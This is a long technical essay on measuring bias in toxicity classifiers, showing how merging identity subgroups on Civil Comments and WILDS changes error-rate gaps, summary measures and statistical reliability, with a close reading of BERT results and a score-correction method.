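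The merged rate of 2/3 can't be a weighted average of the separate rates, which are both 1/2, because the third comment counts in both separate rates but only once in the merged rate. If the classifier flagged only that comment, A and B would still have rates of 1/2, but the merged rate would be 1/3. Merging overlapping subgroups can therefore make a group look worse or better than any of its parts.

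For two subgroups, the correct calculation subtracts whatever they share:

P = (f_A + f_B − f_AB) / (n_A + n_B − n_AB)

Here n_AB is the number of harmless comments in both subgroups, and f_AB is the number of those the classifier flags. Suppose 500 harmless comments in the *WILDS* test data mention both Christians and Muslims, with no other overlap. The religion rate would be 11.6% if the classifier flagged none of the 500 and 9.1% if it flagged all of them. If it flagged them at the Muslim rate, the religion rate would be 11.1%, close to the 11.3% in the table.

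Splitting the comments by exact combination restores the averaging rule. Comments that mention only Christians, only Muslims, or both form three separate groups, and the pooled rate is the weighted average of the three groups' rates. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) distinguishes this approach from defining groups by one attribute at a time, which lets them overlap. But seven religion labels have 127 possible combinations, and many would contain too few comments to measure.

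Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, use combinations that still overlap. They form 31 groups from the combinations of five religions in Civil Comments, and each group contains every comment that mentions all the religions in its combination. A comment about Christians and Jews therefore belongs to the Christian group, the Jewish group and the group for the pair. A comment that mentions three religions belongs to seven groups, so a measure that sums results across groups gives it more influence than a comment about one religion. They also count a religion as mentioned if any rater chose it, which produces more overlap than a majority vote would.

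### Choosing the comparison group

A gap is the difference between a group's error rate and a comparison rate, and merging can change both. Evaluators often take the comparison rate from the comments outside the group (the complement), as Borkan and colleagues do with their "background" data, or from the whole dataset. Switching from the complement to the whole dataset multiplies the gap by 1 − w, where w is the group's share of the harmless comments. This hardly changes the gap for a small group, but the choice matters more after a merge because broad groups are larger.

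The following table uses the eight *WILDS* groups as a complete dataset, again treating them as separate. The overall false positive rate is 14.1%. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the classifier flags the group's harmless comments more often than those in the reference.

| Comments that mention | Gap to complement | Gap to whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | +5.7 | +5.2 |
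| Christians | −8.5 | −6.7 |
| Religion, pooled | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| LGBTQ people | +10.4 | +9.9 |
| Gender, pooled | −3.9 | −2.0 |
| Black people | +14.5 | +13.7 |
| White people | +13.8 | +12.5 |
| Race, pooled | +15.2 | +12.9 |

For Muslims and LGBTQ people, merging reverses the gap. An evaluator who saw only the broad groups would conclude that the classifier is lenient towards comments about religion and gender. The reversal depends partly on the reference, which contains only comments that mention an identity and has many false positives on comments about race. Adding comments that mention no identity could change the signs of the gaps, but the Muslim rate would still be 8 points above the religion rate.

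For race, merging the Black and White groups produces a larger gap to the complement than either group has separately. The Black group's complement includes comments about White people, which the classifier also flags often, and merging removes those comments from the complement. A study that uses complements can therefore report a larger disparity after a merge even though the subgroup rates are the same. The merged gap lies between the two separate gaps when each is measured against the whole dataset, whose rate stays fixed.

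Neither reference shows the gap between Muslims and Christians, which is 11.9 points, about twice the gap between Muslims and either reference in the table. An evaluator who wants to know whether the classifier treats two religions alike has to compare them directly, which is impossible once they are in the same group.

In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) sort fairness measures into three families by what each measure compares. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 suitable measures, 22 of which fit the scheme.

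- **Pairwise measures** compare the groups with one another, two at a time. They suit questions such as whether a classifier treats Muslims and Christians alike.
- **Background measures** compare each group with a reference, such as the whole dataset, the complement or a privileged group.
- **Multi-group measures** take the results for all groups at once and return one number, such as the range or the standard deviation. They show whether an attribute such as religion makes any difference, but not which group it affects.

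The choice of a named reference group needs its own justification. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), an open-source toolkit for auditing models, offers three options: the largest group, the group with the lowest value of the measure, or a historically favoured group. The toolkit divides each group's rate by the reference group's rate, and a user can require the ratio to stay between 0.8 and 1.25.

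Christians are the largest of the three religion groups and have the lowest false positive rate. With Christians as the reference, the ratio is 2.6 for Muslims and 1.7 for other religions, so both fail. Merging the three groups leaves no other religion group to serve as the reference. If the evaluator uses gender instead, the merged religion group has a ratio of 0.93 and passes.

Czarnowska and colleagues point out that a very small difference between two rates can produce a large ratio when both rates are low. Reporting the two rates beside the ratio avoids this problem.

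### Reducing many gaps to one number

Studies with many groups often report a summary of disparity, and the effect of merging depends on the summary used. The table compares five summaries of the *WILDS* false positive rates, in percentage points, before and after merging the eight groups into three.

| Summary | Eight groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rate minus smallest | 20.4 | 15.8 |
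| Sum of distances from the overall rate | 56.1 | 17.7 |
| Average distance from the overall rate | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Average distance, weighted by group size | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Average difference between pairs of groups | 9.6 | 10.5 |

The sum falls by more than two-thirds, mostly because it has fewer terms. Splitting the Muslim comments at random into two halves with the same error rate would raise it, since the same gap would count twice. Czarnowska and colleagues criticise two influential measures for using such sums and argue that a measure shouldn't depend on the number of groups. Dividing by that number solves the problem, but the resulting average can hide a severe gap in one group if many others are small. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting results for each group whenever possible.

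The average difference between pairs rises after the merge because the high rate for race affects a larger share of the pairs. Black and White are two of the eight detailed groups, while race is one of the three broad groups. A study that used this average could report that disparity had increased when the evaluator had only changed the grouping.

Weighting by size limits the influence of small groups, whose rates are less reliable, but it also lets the largest groups dominate again. Xian and colleagues weight each group's distance from an average rate by the group's share of the whole dataset. Their formula gives 0.007 for the three *WILDS* religion groups, treated as separate, which looks negligible despite the large difference between Muslims and Christians. The number is small partly because harmless comments about religion make up only about 15% of the test data.

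Kearns and colleagues also multiply a group's gap by its share of the data, which lets an auditor disregard very small groups. Merging subgroups whose gaps have the same sign adds up these weighted gaps. When shares are calculated from the harmless comments in the eight groups, the weighted gaps are 0.8 points for Black, 1.2 for White and 2.0 for the merged race category.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, defend weighting by group size because a high error rate affects more people in a larger group. In their example, one group contains 70% of the people who should receive a negative result and the other contains 30%. Two classifiers each have a false positive rate of 80% for one group and 60% for the other, but the groups are swapped. The simple difference in rates is the same for both classifiers, while the size-weighted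 index is 0.06 for one and 0.04 for the other. Weighting by size suits an estimate of total inequality, but it is less suitable for checking whether a classifier treats a small community badly, because the community's size then reduces the measured harm.

### Splitting the variation

An evaluator can also calculate how much of the variation in detailed rates a merge discards. For separate groups, the total splits exactly into a part between the broad groups and a part within them:

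Σ wₛ (pₛ − P_all)² = Σ W_b (P_b − P_all)² + Σ wₛ (pₛ − P_b)²

Here wₛ and pₛ are the share and rate of a detailed group, W_b and P_b are those of a broad group, and P_all is the rate over all the groups. The last term compares each detailed group with the broad group that contains it. Merging removes this term and keeps the first term on the right.

In the *WILDS* example, 63% of the variation lies between religion, gender and race, and 37% lies within them. Religion and gender each account for about half of the variation within groups, and race for less than 1%. An evaluator could therefore merge Black and White with little effect on the numbers while keeping Muslim and LGBTQ separate. The share within groups can be larger elsewhere. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) cites work by Movva and colleagues on clinical risk models, in which variation within four common ethnic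 groups often exceeded the variation between them.

Speicher and colleagues use the same kind of split but start from differences between individuals, which makes the between-group part look much smaller. Among the harmless religion comments in *WILDS*, differences between the three religion groups account for only 2.6% of the variation in whether the classifier flags a comment. Most of the rest arises because any group with a rate between 0% and 100% contains both flagged and unflagged comments. In Speicher and colleagues' test on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, one classifier's overall unfairness peaked near 0.6, while the between-group part peaked at only 0.01. A small between-group share doesn't show that the groups receive similar treatment.

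They also prove that dividing groups further, such as splitting racial groups by gender, can never reduce the between-group part of the variation. If each person forms a separate group, that part accounts for all the variation. A finer grouping will therefore nearly always appear to reveal more disparity, and some of the increase may be sampling noise.

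## Checking whether each group is large enough to measure

The main statistical argument for coarsening is that small groups give unreliable error rates. A test set is a sample, and a second sample of comments from the same sites would give somewhat different rates. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this sampling error. For a rate p measured on n comments,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here n counts only the comments used to calculate the rate, which are the toxic ones for a true positive rate and the harmless ones for a false positive rate.

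| Comments behind the rate | SE of a true positive rate of 70% | SE of a false positive rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 3,000 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many comments, and merging groups is the easiest way to get them. In the *WILDS* test data, "other religions" has 520 toxic comments, so its true positive rate has a standard error of 2.0 points. Merging the three religion groups gives about 3,400 toxic comments and lowers the standard error to 0.8 points.

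A subgroup's total size can be misleading because each rate is measured on only some of its examples. Suppose a test set has 100 comments about Hindus, 20 of them toxic, and the classifier flags 14 of the 20. The true positive rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The actual rate is usually within two standard errors of the measured one, so it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The false positive rate is more reliable because it uses the other 80 comments. If that rate is 10%, its standard error is 3.4 points.

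The standard error of a gap between two groups is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), because both groups' estimates have error. For two subgroups like this one, that is 14.5 points, so chance alone could produce a 25-point difference in their true positive rates.

An evaluator can also use the formula to work out how large a test set needs to be. A standard error of 2 points on a true positive rate of 70% requires about 525 toxic comments. In *WILDS*, 23% of the comments that mention Muslims are toxic, but only 9% of those that mention Christians. The evaluator would need about 2,300 comments that mention Muslims and 5,600 that mention Christians. Counting the toxic comments directly is safer than relying on published percentages. Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality are toxic, while *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) reports 19%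 for almost the same number of comments from the same dataset.

The simple formula is unreliable in very small samples. If the classifier caught all 20 toxic comments, the formula would give a standard error of zero, although a classifier with a true rate of 86% would also catch all 20 about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, advises against intervals based on this formula when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples, and recommends Bayesian intervals or classical methods designed for small samples. One such classical method, the Wilson interval, gives 48% to 85% for 14 out of 20.

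The position paper also objects that the formula assumes the examples are independent. Comments under the same news article often share a subject and reply to one another, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

### How small is too small

Some audits call a classifier unfair whenever a gap exceeds a fixed size, such as 20 points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They instead use a hypothesis test, which counts a gap as a violation only if sampling noise would be unlikely to produce it.

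Their main measure is the difference between a group's rate of favourable predictions and everyone else's. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable predictions, they apply a standard test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian test, which generates many sets of rates that are plausible given the counts and calculates the difference in each. The test indicates a violation if the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero.

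Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small for any result to count as a violation. If the classifier gives half the population an unfavourable prediction, a group of 10 needs at least nine unfavourable predictions to show a disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets an unfavourable prediction, even a group whose members all get one needs at least 35 members to show a disadvantage.

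Similar limits apply to error rates. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments overall. Even if it flags none of the harmless comments about a subgroup, an evaluator would need about 35 of them to conclude that the subgroup's false positive rate is lower. If the classifier catches 70% of toxic comments overall and a subgroup has 20 toxic comments, the evaluator could conclude that the subgroup's true positive rate is lower only if the classifier caught nine or fewer (45%).

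A small group that passes such a test may still face a large disparity, because the test had little chance of detecting one. The interval around the gap is more informative than the pass-or-fail result because it shows how large a disparity is consistent with the data.

### The cut-offs in use

Studies of Civil Comments have set different minimum sizes for a separate group. The last column of the table shows the standard error of a 70% true positive rate for a group that just meets the minimum. If a study's rule doesn't set a minimum number of toxic comments, the calculation assumes that 20% of the group's comments are toxic.

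| Study | Minimum size | Groups with their own result | SE at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldini and colleagues | 100 test comments | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, White, male, female, LGBT | 10.2 points |
| Kaggle competition | More than 500 test comments | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, White, male, female, gay or lesbian, psychiatric or mental illness | 4.6 points |
| *WILDS* | 500 toxic and 500 harmless test comments | Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White, male, female, LGBTQ | 2.0 points |

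Kaggle is the website that hosted Jigsaw's competition. notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a course page that copies the competition's rules, explains that the minimum applied to the two test portions combined. It removed 15 of the 24 labels:

- transgender and other gender
- heterosexual, bisexual and other sexual orientation
- Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religion
- Asian, Latino and other race or ethnicity
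- physical, intellectual or learning, and other disability

Some of the groups that were kept barely met the minimum size. *MAFIA* (2024), which presents a method for reducing bias in language models, lists 5,155 test comments for female, 835 for Jewish and 511 for psychiatric or mental illness. The mental illness group would also have been excluded if it had had eleven fewer comments.

Baldini and colleagues' minimum removes nearly the same labels, although it looks much more lenient, because they used only one of the two test portions. They report no separate results for the Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other religion, Asian, Latino, other race and heterosexual labels. No label in the data is called "LGBT", so their group of that name could be the gay or lesbian label renamed or several labels merged. They did not analyze disability.

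*WILDS* sets the strictest minimum. Its mapping leaves out eight labels and merges the Jewish label and the gay or lesbian label into larger groups, so those two have no separate results.

None of the three gives separate results for the labels Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, Asian, Latino, bisexual or transgender, mainly because the test sets are small. Borkan and colleagues reported results for every identity with more than 100 short comments (those under 100 characters), which included Asian, Latino and atheist. They could do this because they were testing existing classifiers and used the whole labelled dataset as test data.

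For example, Borkan and colleagues count 2,499 comments with the transgender label in the competition's training portion, 21% of them toxic. That gives about 530 toxic comments and nearly 2,000 harmless ones, enough to pass even the *WILDS* minimum. At the same frequency, the two test portions together would contain only about 270 such comments, fewer than 60 of them toxic. An evaluator can use all the training comments if the classifier never trained on Civil Comments. Otherwise, the evaluator has to hold some comments back from training, as *WILDS* did when it tripled the size of the test set.

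### Why more groups show larger gaps

Small groups also distort any number that summarises many groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments in every group, so there is no real disparity. An evaluator tests it on 24 groups, using 100 harmless comments from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so some groups will come out near 5% and others near 15%.

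Subtracting the smallest rate from the largest picks out the two most extreme errors. With 24 groups of equal size, the expected difference is about 3.9 standard errors, or 11.7 points. The next table shows the effect of merging the same 2,400 comments into fewer groups.

| Grouping | SE of each rate | Expected largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 24 groups of 100 | 3.0 points | 11.7 points |
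| 12 groups of 200 | 2.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 6 groups of 400 | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 groups of 800 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

An evaluator who compared the first and last rows might conclude that coarsening had hidden a 10-point disparity, even though no disparity existed. Group size and the number of groups both affect the expected difference. It is 1.8 points for three groups of 800 and 5.1 points for three groups of 100. Increasing the number of groups of 100 from three to 24 adds another 6.6 points.

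Testing each group separately doesn't solve the problem by itself, because 24 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of producing at least one false alarm.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the problem affects all the common summaries. They collected five from research papers and open-source fairness tools, and added a sixth, the variance, which they had not found in use. In the formulas, Yₖ is the measured rate of group k, Ȳ is the mean of the K measured rates, and α is a constant other than 0 or 1 that the evaluator chooses.

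| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | max Yₖ − min Yₖ |
| Largest divided by smallest | max Yₖ / min Yₖ |
| Largest distance from the mean | largest absolute value of Yₖ − Ȳ |
| Mean absolute deviation | average absolute value of Yₖ − Ȳ |
| Variance | Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) |
| Generalized entropy index | Σ [ (Yₖ / Ȳ)^α − 1 ] / ( Kα(α − 1) ) |

In simulations with 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups, all six summaries came out too high on average. For the mean absolute deviation, Lum and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. If μₖ is group k's true rate and μ̄ is the mean of the true rates, then

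E|Yₖ − Ȳ| > |E(Yₖ − Ȳ)| = |μₖ − μ̄|

where E stands for the average over many possible samples. For example, suppose that a group's true rate equals the mean, but its measured rate is 2 points too high in half of all samples and 2 points too low in the other half. The errors average zero, but the distance from the mean is 2 points every time. The effect is strongest when the true differences are small compared with the noise. When a group's rate is far above the mean, noise rarely pushes it below, so positive and negative errors nearly cancel.

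For the variance, they derive the exact size of the bias. If σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate, then

expected observed variance = true variance + (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²) / K

The added term is the mean sampling variance. Sampling error raises each squared rate by σₖ² on average, but it raises the squared mean by only a small fraction of the sum of the σₖ² values. In the example with no real disparity, sampling noise alone produces an expected variance of 9 squared points for the 24 groups and 1.1 for the three merged groups.

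Lum and colleagues warn that this bias can make one attribute look more unfair than another only because it has more categories. A team might then retrain a model to remove a disparity that doesn't exist, making the model less accurate for everyone. Using fewer groups doesn't always reduce the bias, because a few groups of very uneven size can produce more of it than many groups of equal size.

### Correcting the summary

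To correct the observed variance, the evaluator subtracts the average of the groups' sampling variances and sets any negative result to zero. Each group's sampling variance is estimated as Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, where Yₖ is the group's rate and nₖ is the number of examples behind it. Lum and colleagues trace this correction to 1954 work by the statistician William Cochran.

The correction makes almost no difference to the eight *WILDS* groups in the previous section. The variance of their false positive rates is 64.5 squared points, and the mean sampling variance is 0.3. The disparities are therefore far too large for the choice of test comments to explain, although the rates also vary between training runs. If each group had 100 harmless comments, the mean sampling variance would have been about 14.

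The correction assumes that the groups' sampling errors are independent, but they often aren't when comments are grouped by the identities they mention. If the same comment counts under both male and female, an unlucky result on it moves both rates in the same direction, so it adds less to the difference between them. Subtracting the full sampling variance then removes too much. Splitting the comments by exact combination of identities avoids this but makes the groups smaller.

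An evaluator also needs an interval around the corrected variance, and the usual tool is the bootstrap. It draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time. This fails here because each new sample adds a second layer of noise to data that already contain one. If p is the group's true rate and n its size, the sampling variance of a resampled rate is

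2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

This is almost twice the original sampling variance. With 100 comments and a rate of 10%, it is 17.9 squared points instead of 9. Subtracting the usual correction from each new sample leaves about 9 squared points of noise, so the bootstrap would show a disparity even if all the groups had the same true rate. Lum and colleagues' double-corrected estimator instead subtracts the average of the larger amount, calculated from the resampled rates.

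They tested the three versions on 5,000 simulated observations in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 50 each | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | 50 each | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
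| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The first two methods never captured the true value when there was no disparity. The double-corrected intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time when the rates differed, and more often than that when the rates were equal.

Lum and colleagues then used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census database. They trained a classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on 30% of the people, grouped by race into five groups and by age into eight. White people made up 86% of this test set, and the smallest racial group made up 0.9%. The oldest age group made up 0.1%, or about 15 people, and its true positive rate is calculated only from the high earners among them.

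The uncorrected intervals for the true positive rate indicated a clear disparity by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, so the data could not rule out equal treatment. The smallest groups have too few high earners to determine whether a disparity exists.

These results mean that an evaluator can't compare raw gaps measured at different levels of detail. The same classifier could show a range of 12 points across 24 labels and 2 points across three broad groups, even with no real disparity at either level. Corrected variances are a better basis for comparison. If the corrected variance still falls after a merge, the evaluator has some evidence that the broad groups hide real differences.

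### What small groups lose

A broad group's rate is more precise than a subgroup's, but it is often a poor estimate of the subgroup's rate. Using it introduces an error equal to the true difference between the two rates, while using the subgroup's own measured rate introduces sampling error. Ignoring the small sampling error in the broad group's rate, that rate is the closer estimate on average only when the true difference is smaller than the subgroup's standard error.

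In *WILDS*, the false positive rate is 19.3% for comments that mention Muslims and 11.3% for religion as a whole. If these are the true rates, a sample of 25 harmless comments that mention Muslims would usually give a better estimate of the rate for that group than the pooled figure based on 20,436 comments. For comments that mention Black people, the pooled rate for race is less than a percentage point from the group's own rate, so pooling would be better for any sample smaller than about 3,500. But the evaluator doesn't know how much a small subgroup differs from the broad category before measuring it. A statistical model that partially pools small groups offers a compromise.

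Dropping a small group avoids a noisy estimate but leaves no estimate for that group. Lum and colleagues point out that this can further marginalise groups that are already marginalised. Dropping groups can also affect later models. Hugging Face's *unbiased toxic roberta*, which documents a public toxicity classifier, shows that its developers applied the competition's 500-comment rule to training as well as evaluation. They trained the model to predict identity labels alongside toxicity, but only labels that passed the rule, so it was not trained to predict the labels Hindu, Asian or transgender.

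## Toxicity classifiers measured at both levels

An evaluator can see what merging hides in a real classifier only by comparing results for broad groups and their subgroups from the same model and test data. Baldini and colleagues give such results for BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that researchers often adapt to classify text. The comparison is one table in a much larger study, where nearly everything else uses only broad groups.

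### Fourteen models and three broad groups

Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned 14 language models pretrained on English to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The models range from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to DeBERTa-large, with 400 million, so all are small by current standards. They trained and tested each model separately on Civil Comments and on HateXplain, where they counted both offensive posts and hate speech as toxic.

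| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Religion (test) | Race (test) | Gender (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1,443,899 | 97,320 | 3,316 | 1,911 | 4,367 |
| HateXplain | 15,383 | 1,924 | 468 | 685 | 375 |

They used broad groups mostly for practical reasons: unknown authors, small subgroups and heavy overlap between labels. Small subgroups are a bigger problem in HateXplain, where 1% of the test data is only 19 posts, compared with about 970 comments in Civil Comments.

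All 14 models were about 95% accurate on Civil Comments, but their equalized-odds gaps differed by as much as 0.10. On HateXplain, the gaps differed by as much as 0.15. Larger models had slightly smaller gaps on average, though size accounted for only about 13% of the variation on Civil Comments and 4% on HateXplain. More training data kept reducing the gap on Civil Comments even after accuracy levelled off.

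The gap also changed when they retrained the same model with 11 different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the model's last layers. On Civil Comments, the gap for one model varied by up to 0.05. On HateXplain, the religion gap for DeBERTa-large ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless posts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, so a developer who chose a version by accuracy alone could have ended up with either extreme of the gap.

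These results may not hold for subgroups. ELECTRA-large had the best combination of accuracy and fairness for religion on Civil Comments, but Baldini and colleagues don't separately report its error gap for comments about Muslims. A news site worried about those comments can't tell whether ELECTRA-large would be the best choice.

### BERT's gaps for religion, race and gender

BERT's gap on Civil Comments was measured for each broad group and for the larger subgroups inside it. Both levels were measured again after applying a correction designed to shrink the broad group's gap.

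| Comments that mention | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Religion, pooled** | **0.18** | **0.08** |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| **Race, pooled** | **0.10** | **0.09** |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| **Gender, pooled** | **0.10** | **0.05** |
| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
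| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Before the correction, the religion gap of 0.18 was close to the gap for comments about Muslims but three times the gap for comments about Jews. Merging the labels therefore did little to hide the worst result in this category, and mainly made the problem look more general than it was. The high figure suggests that the religion group included comments about Muslims, although "Muslim" is missing from the published list of labels. Comments about Christians and Jews alone would probably have produced a gap of 0.10 or less.

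Merging had the opposite effect on race and gender. Both have a pooled gap of 0.10, lower than the gap for any subgroup listed under them. This can happen when subgroups overlap, when their differences cancel out, or when the broad group includes labels without a result of their own, such as Asian and Latino. If a company allowed gaps of up to 0.11, race and gender would pass, but all five of their listed subgroups would fail.

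The pooled and subgroup figures also suggest different priorities. Religion looks like the main problem in the pooled figures, with race and gender tied well behind it. The subgroup figures rank comments about Muslims first and comments about LGBT people second, ahead of comments about Christians and Jews. A team that used the pooled figures to decide what to fix would probably leave comments about LGBT people until later.

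Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The table gives one figure per group with no error range, and the pooled race gap is only 0.02 to 0.03 below its subgroups' gaps. Changing the seed can move a gap by 0.05, so another version of BERT might not show the same pattern. But a seed that raises the gap for comments about Black people may also raise the gap for race, which would make the difference between them steadier than either figure. Calculating that difference for each of the 11 seeds would show how much it varies.

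The 0.14 difference between comments about Muslims and comments about Jews is much larger than the seed variation. But Baldini and colleagues measured that variation only on broad groups, and smaller groups probably vary more.

### A correction fitted only to broad groups

The correction, called Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the classifier's scores without retraining it. It treats each score as the probability that a comment is toxic and changes the scores only as much as needed to keep unfairness within a limit. The limit requires that, among toxic comments, the average score for comments about religion be within a set distance of the average for other comments. The same applies among harmless comments. A cut-off then turns the new scores into decisions. Baldini and colleagues tried many combinations of limit and cut-off, and looked for those that gave the smallest gap for a given level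 of balanced accuracy.

The limit applies to the broad group's average, so the method can meet it without helping every subgroup. For gender, the pooled gap halved from 0.10 to 0.05, and the gaps for men and women fell by almost as much. The gap for LGBT comments did not change, so it went from one and a half times the pooled gap to three times. Reporting only the broad result would make the correction look successful, even though one of the groups that most needed it got no benefit.

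Chance probably doesn't explain a contrast this large. If "LGBT" here means the gay or lesbian label, its frequency in the training data implies that the test set contains about 590 comments with that label, roughly 170 of them toxic. A true positive rate measured on 170 comments has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so sampling error could explain a difference of a few points but probably not ten.

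Religion shows a milder version of the same problem. The correction removed 70% of the gap for comments about Christians, 45% for comments about Muslims and none for comments about Jews, where the gap was already small. The gap for Muslims was twice the gap for Christians before the correction and nearly four times as large afterwards, although the absolute difference fell slightly.

Baldini and colleagues interpret the results more favourably, noting that the correction lowered most subgroup gaps without overly favouring one subgroup, and that the unchanged gaps mostly belonged to the smallest subgroups. No listed subgroup got worse, which counts in the method's favour because a correction based only on an average could easily help one subgroup at another's expense. But small subgroups have little influence on that average, so the method is most likely to miss them. The table has no results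 for the smallest labels, such as Hindu or transgender.

They also did not examine how a correction for one broad group affects the others. Many comments mention both religion and race, so rescoring comments about one could change the error rates for the other.

The correction was less reliable on HateXplain, where some improvements on the data used to tune it disappeared on the test data. An older method by Hardt and colleagues reduced the gap substantially for every model there, but it sometimes lowered balanced accuracy by more than six points.

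### Whether men and women justify a gender group

Baldini and colleagues use the table to defend broad groups. Comments about men and comments about women have similar gaps before the correction (0.13 and 0.12) and equal gaps after it (0.07 for both). They conclude that the classifier has a problem with discussion of gender in general rather than with one gender, and that this justifies fitting the correction to the whole group.

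The overlap between the two labels weakens this argument, because it would make their results similar anyway. In the training data, comments labeled with both make up 40% of those about men and about a third of those about women. Suppose the same shares hold for harmless comments, and a classifier wrongly flags 20% of those that mention only men, 10% of those that mention only women and 15% of those that mention both. The measured false positive rates would be 18% for men and 11.7% for women, a difference of about six points instead of ten. Comparing only comments that mention just one of the two groups would avoid this.

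Similar gaps can also come from different errors. The 0.13 gap for men could come from missed abuse, and the 0.12 gap for women from harmless comments wrongly flagged. Those errors would need different fixes, but the table doesn't include the underlying rates needed to distinguish them.

Even if men and women do get the same treatment, that conclusion doesn't extend to the rest of the gender group, which includes LGBT comments. Those had a larger gap, and the correction failed to reduce it. The conclusion also doesn't extend to religion, where the subgroup gaps range from 0.06 to 0.20. Race fits the argument better, since comments about Black and White people had similar gaps both before and after the correction, and similar false positive rates in the *WILDS* data.

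In their ethics statement, Baldini and colleagues warn that broad groups may obscure how a model behaves towards finer ones, giving women and men as an example. This caution fits their evidence better than the general defence does. The table supports using a joint group to correct BERT's errors on comments about men and women, but it supports little else.

### Differences inside a single label

A detailed label can hide differences too, because it covers several words that a classifier may treat differently. Borkan and colleagues showed this in 2019 with two versions of Perspective API. They inserted 50 identity terms into templates to make 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic. Each sentence was clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever term it contained, so a large difference between terms had to come from the classifier.

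One of their measures looks for harmless sentences that score too high. It is the probability that a toxic sentence without the term gets a higher score than a harmless sentence with it:

BPSN AUC = P(score of a toxic sentence without the term > score of a harmless sentence with the term)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". A value of 1 means the classifier always puts the two sentences in the right order, and random scores would give 0.5.

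A second measure, the average equality gap, detects smaller shifts. For harmless sentences, it is the probability that a sentence with the term scores higher than one from the rest of the data, minus one half. Zero means no shift. The gap ranges from −0.5, when sentences with the term always score lower, to 0.5, when they always score higher.

The next table gives both measures for seven terms. The last row is their simple average, which approximates the result for one merged group if each term appears in the same number of sentences.

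| Term | BPSN AUC, older model | BPSN AUC, newer model | Shift, older model | Shift, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| lgbt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| lgbtq | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | **0.80** | **0.96** | **0.29** | **0.31** |

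The older model did worse than chance on "homosexual", scoring a harmless sentence with that word higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. It made essentially no such mistakes with "lgbtq". The Civil Comments label "homosexual, gay or lesbian" covers the first three terms, whose BPSN AUC runs from 0.43 to 0.67. Although this label is one of the most detailed in the dataset, an evaluator who used it would still average over words that the classifier treated quite differently.

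Averages over a merged group can give the wrong impression of progress. Between the two versions, the shifts for five of the seven terms moved closer to zero, yet the average shift rose slightly, from 0.29 to 0.31. The older model had scored harmless sentences with "lgbtq" too low, which partly cancelled the high scores for the other terms, so fixing this error raised the average. The shifts for "bisexual" and "queer" moved further towards toxicity, which the improved average BPSN AUC does not reflect.

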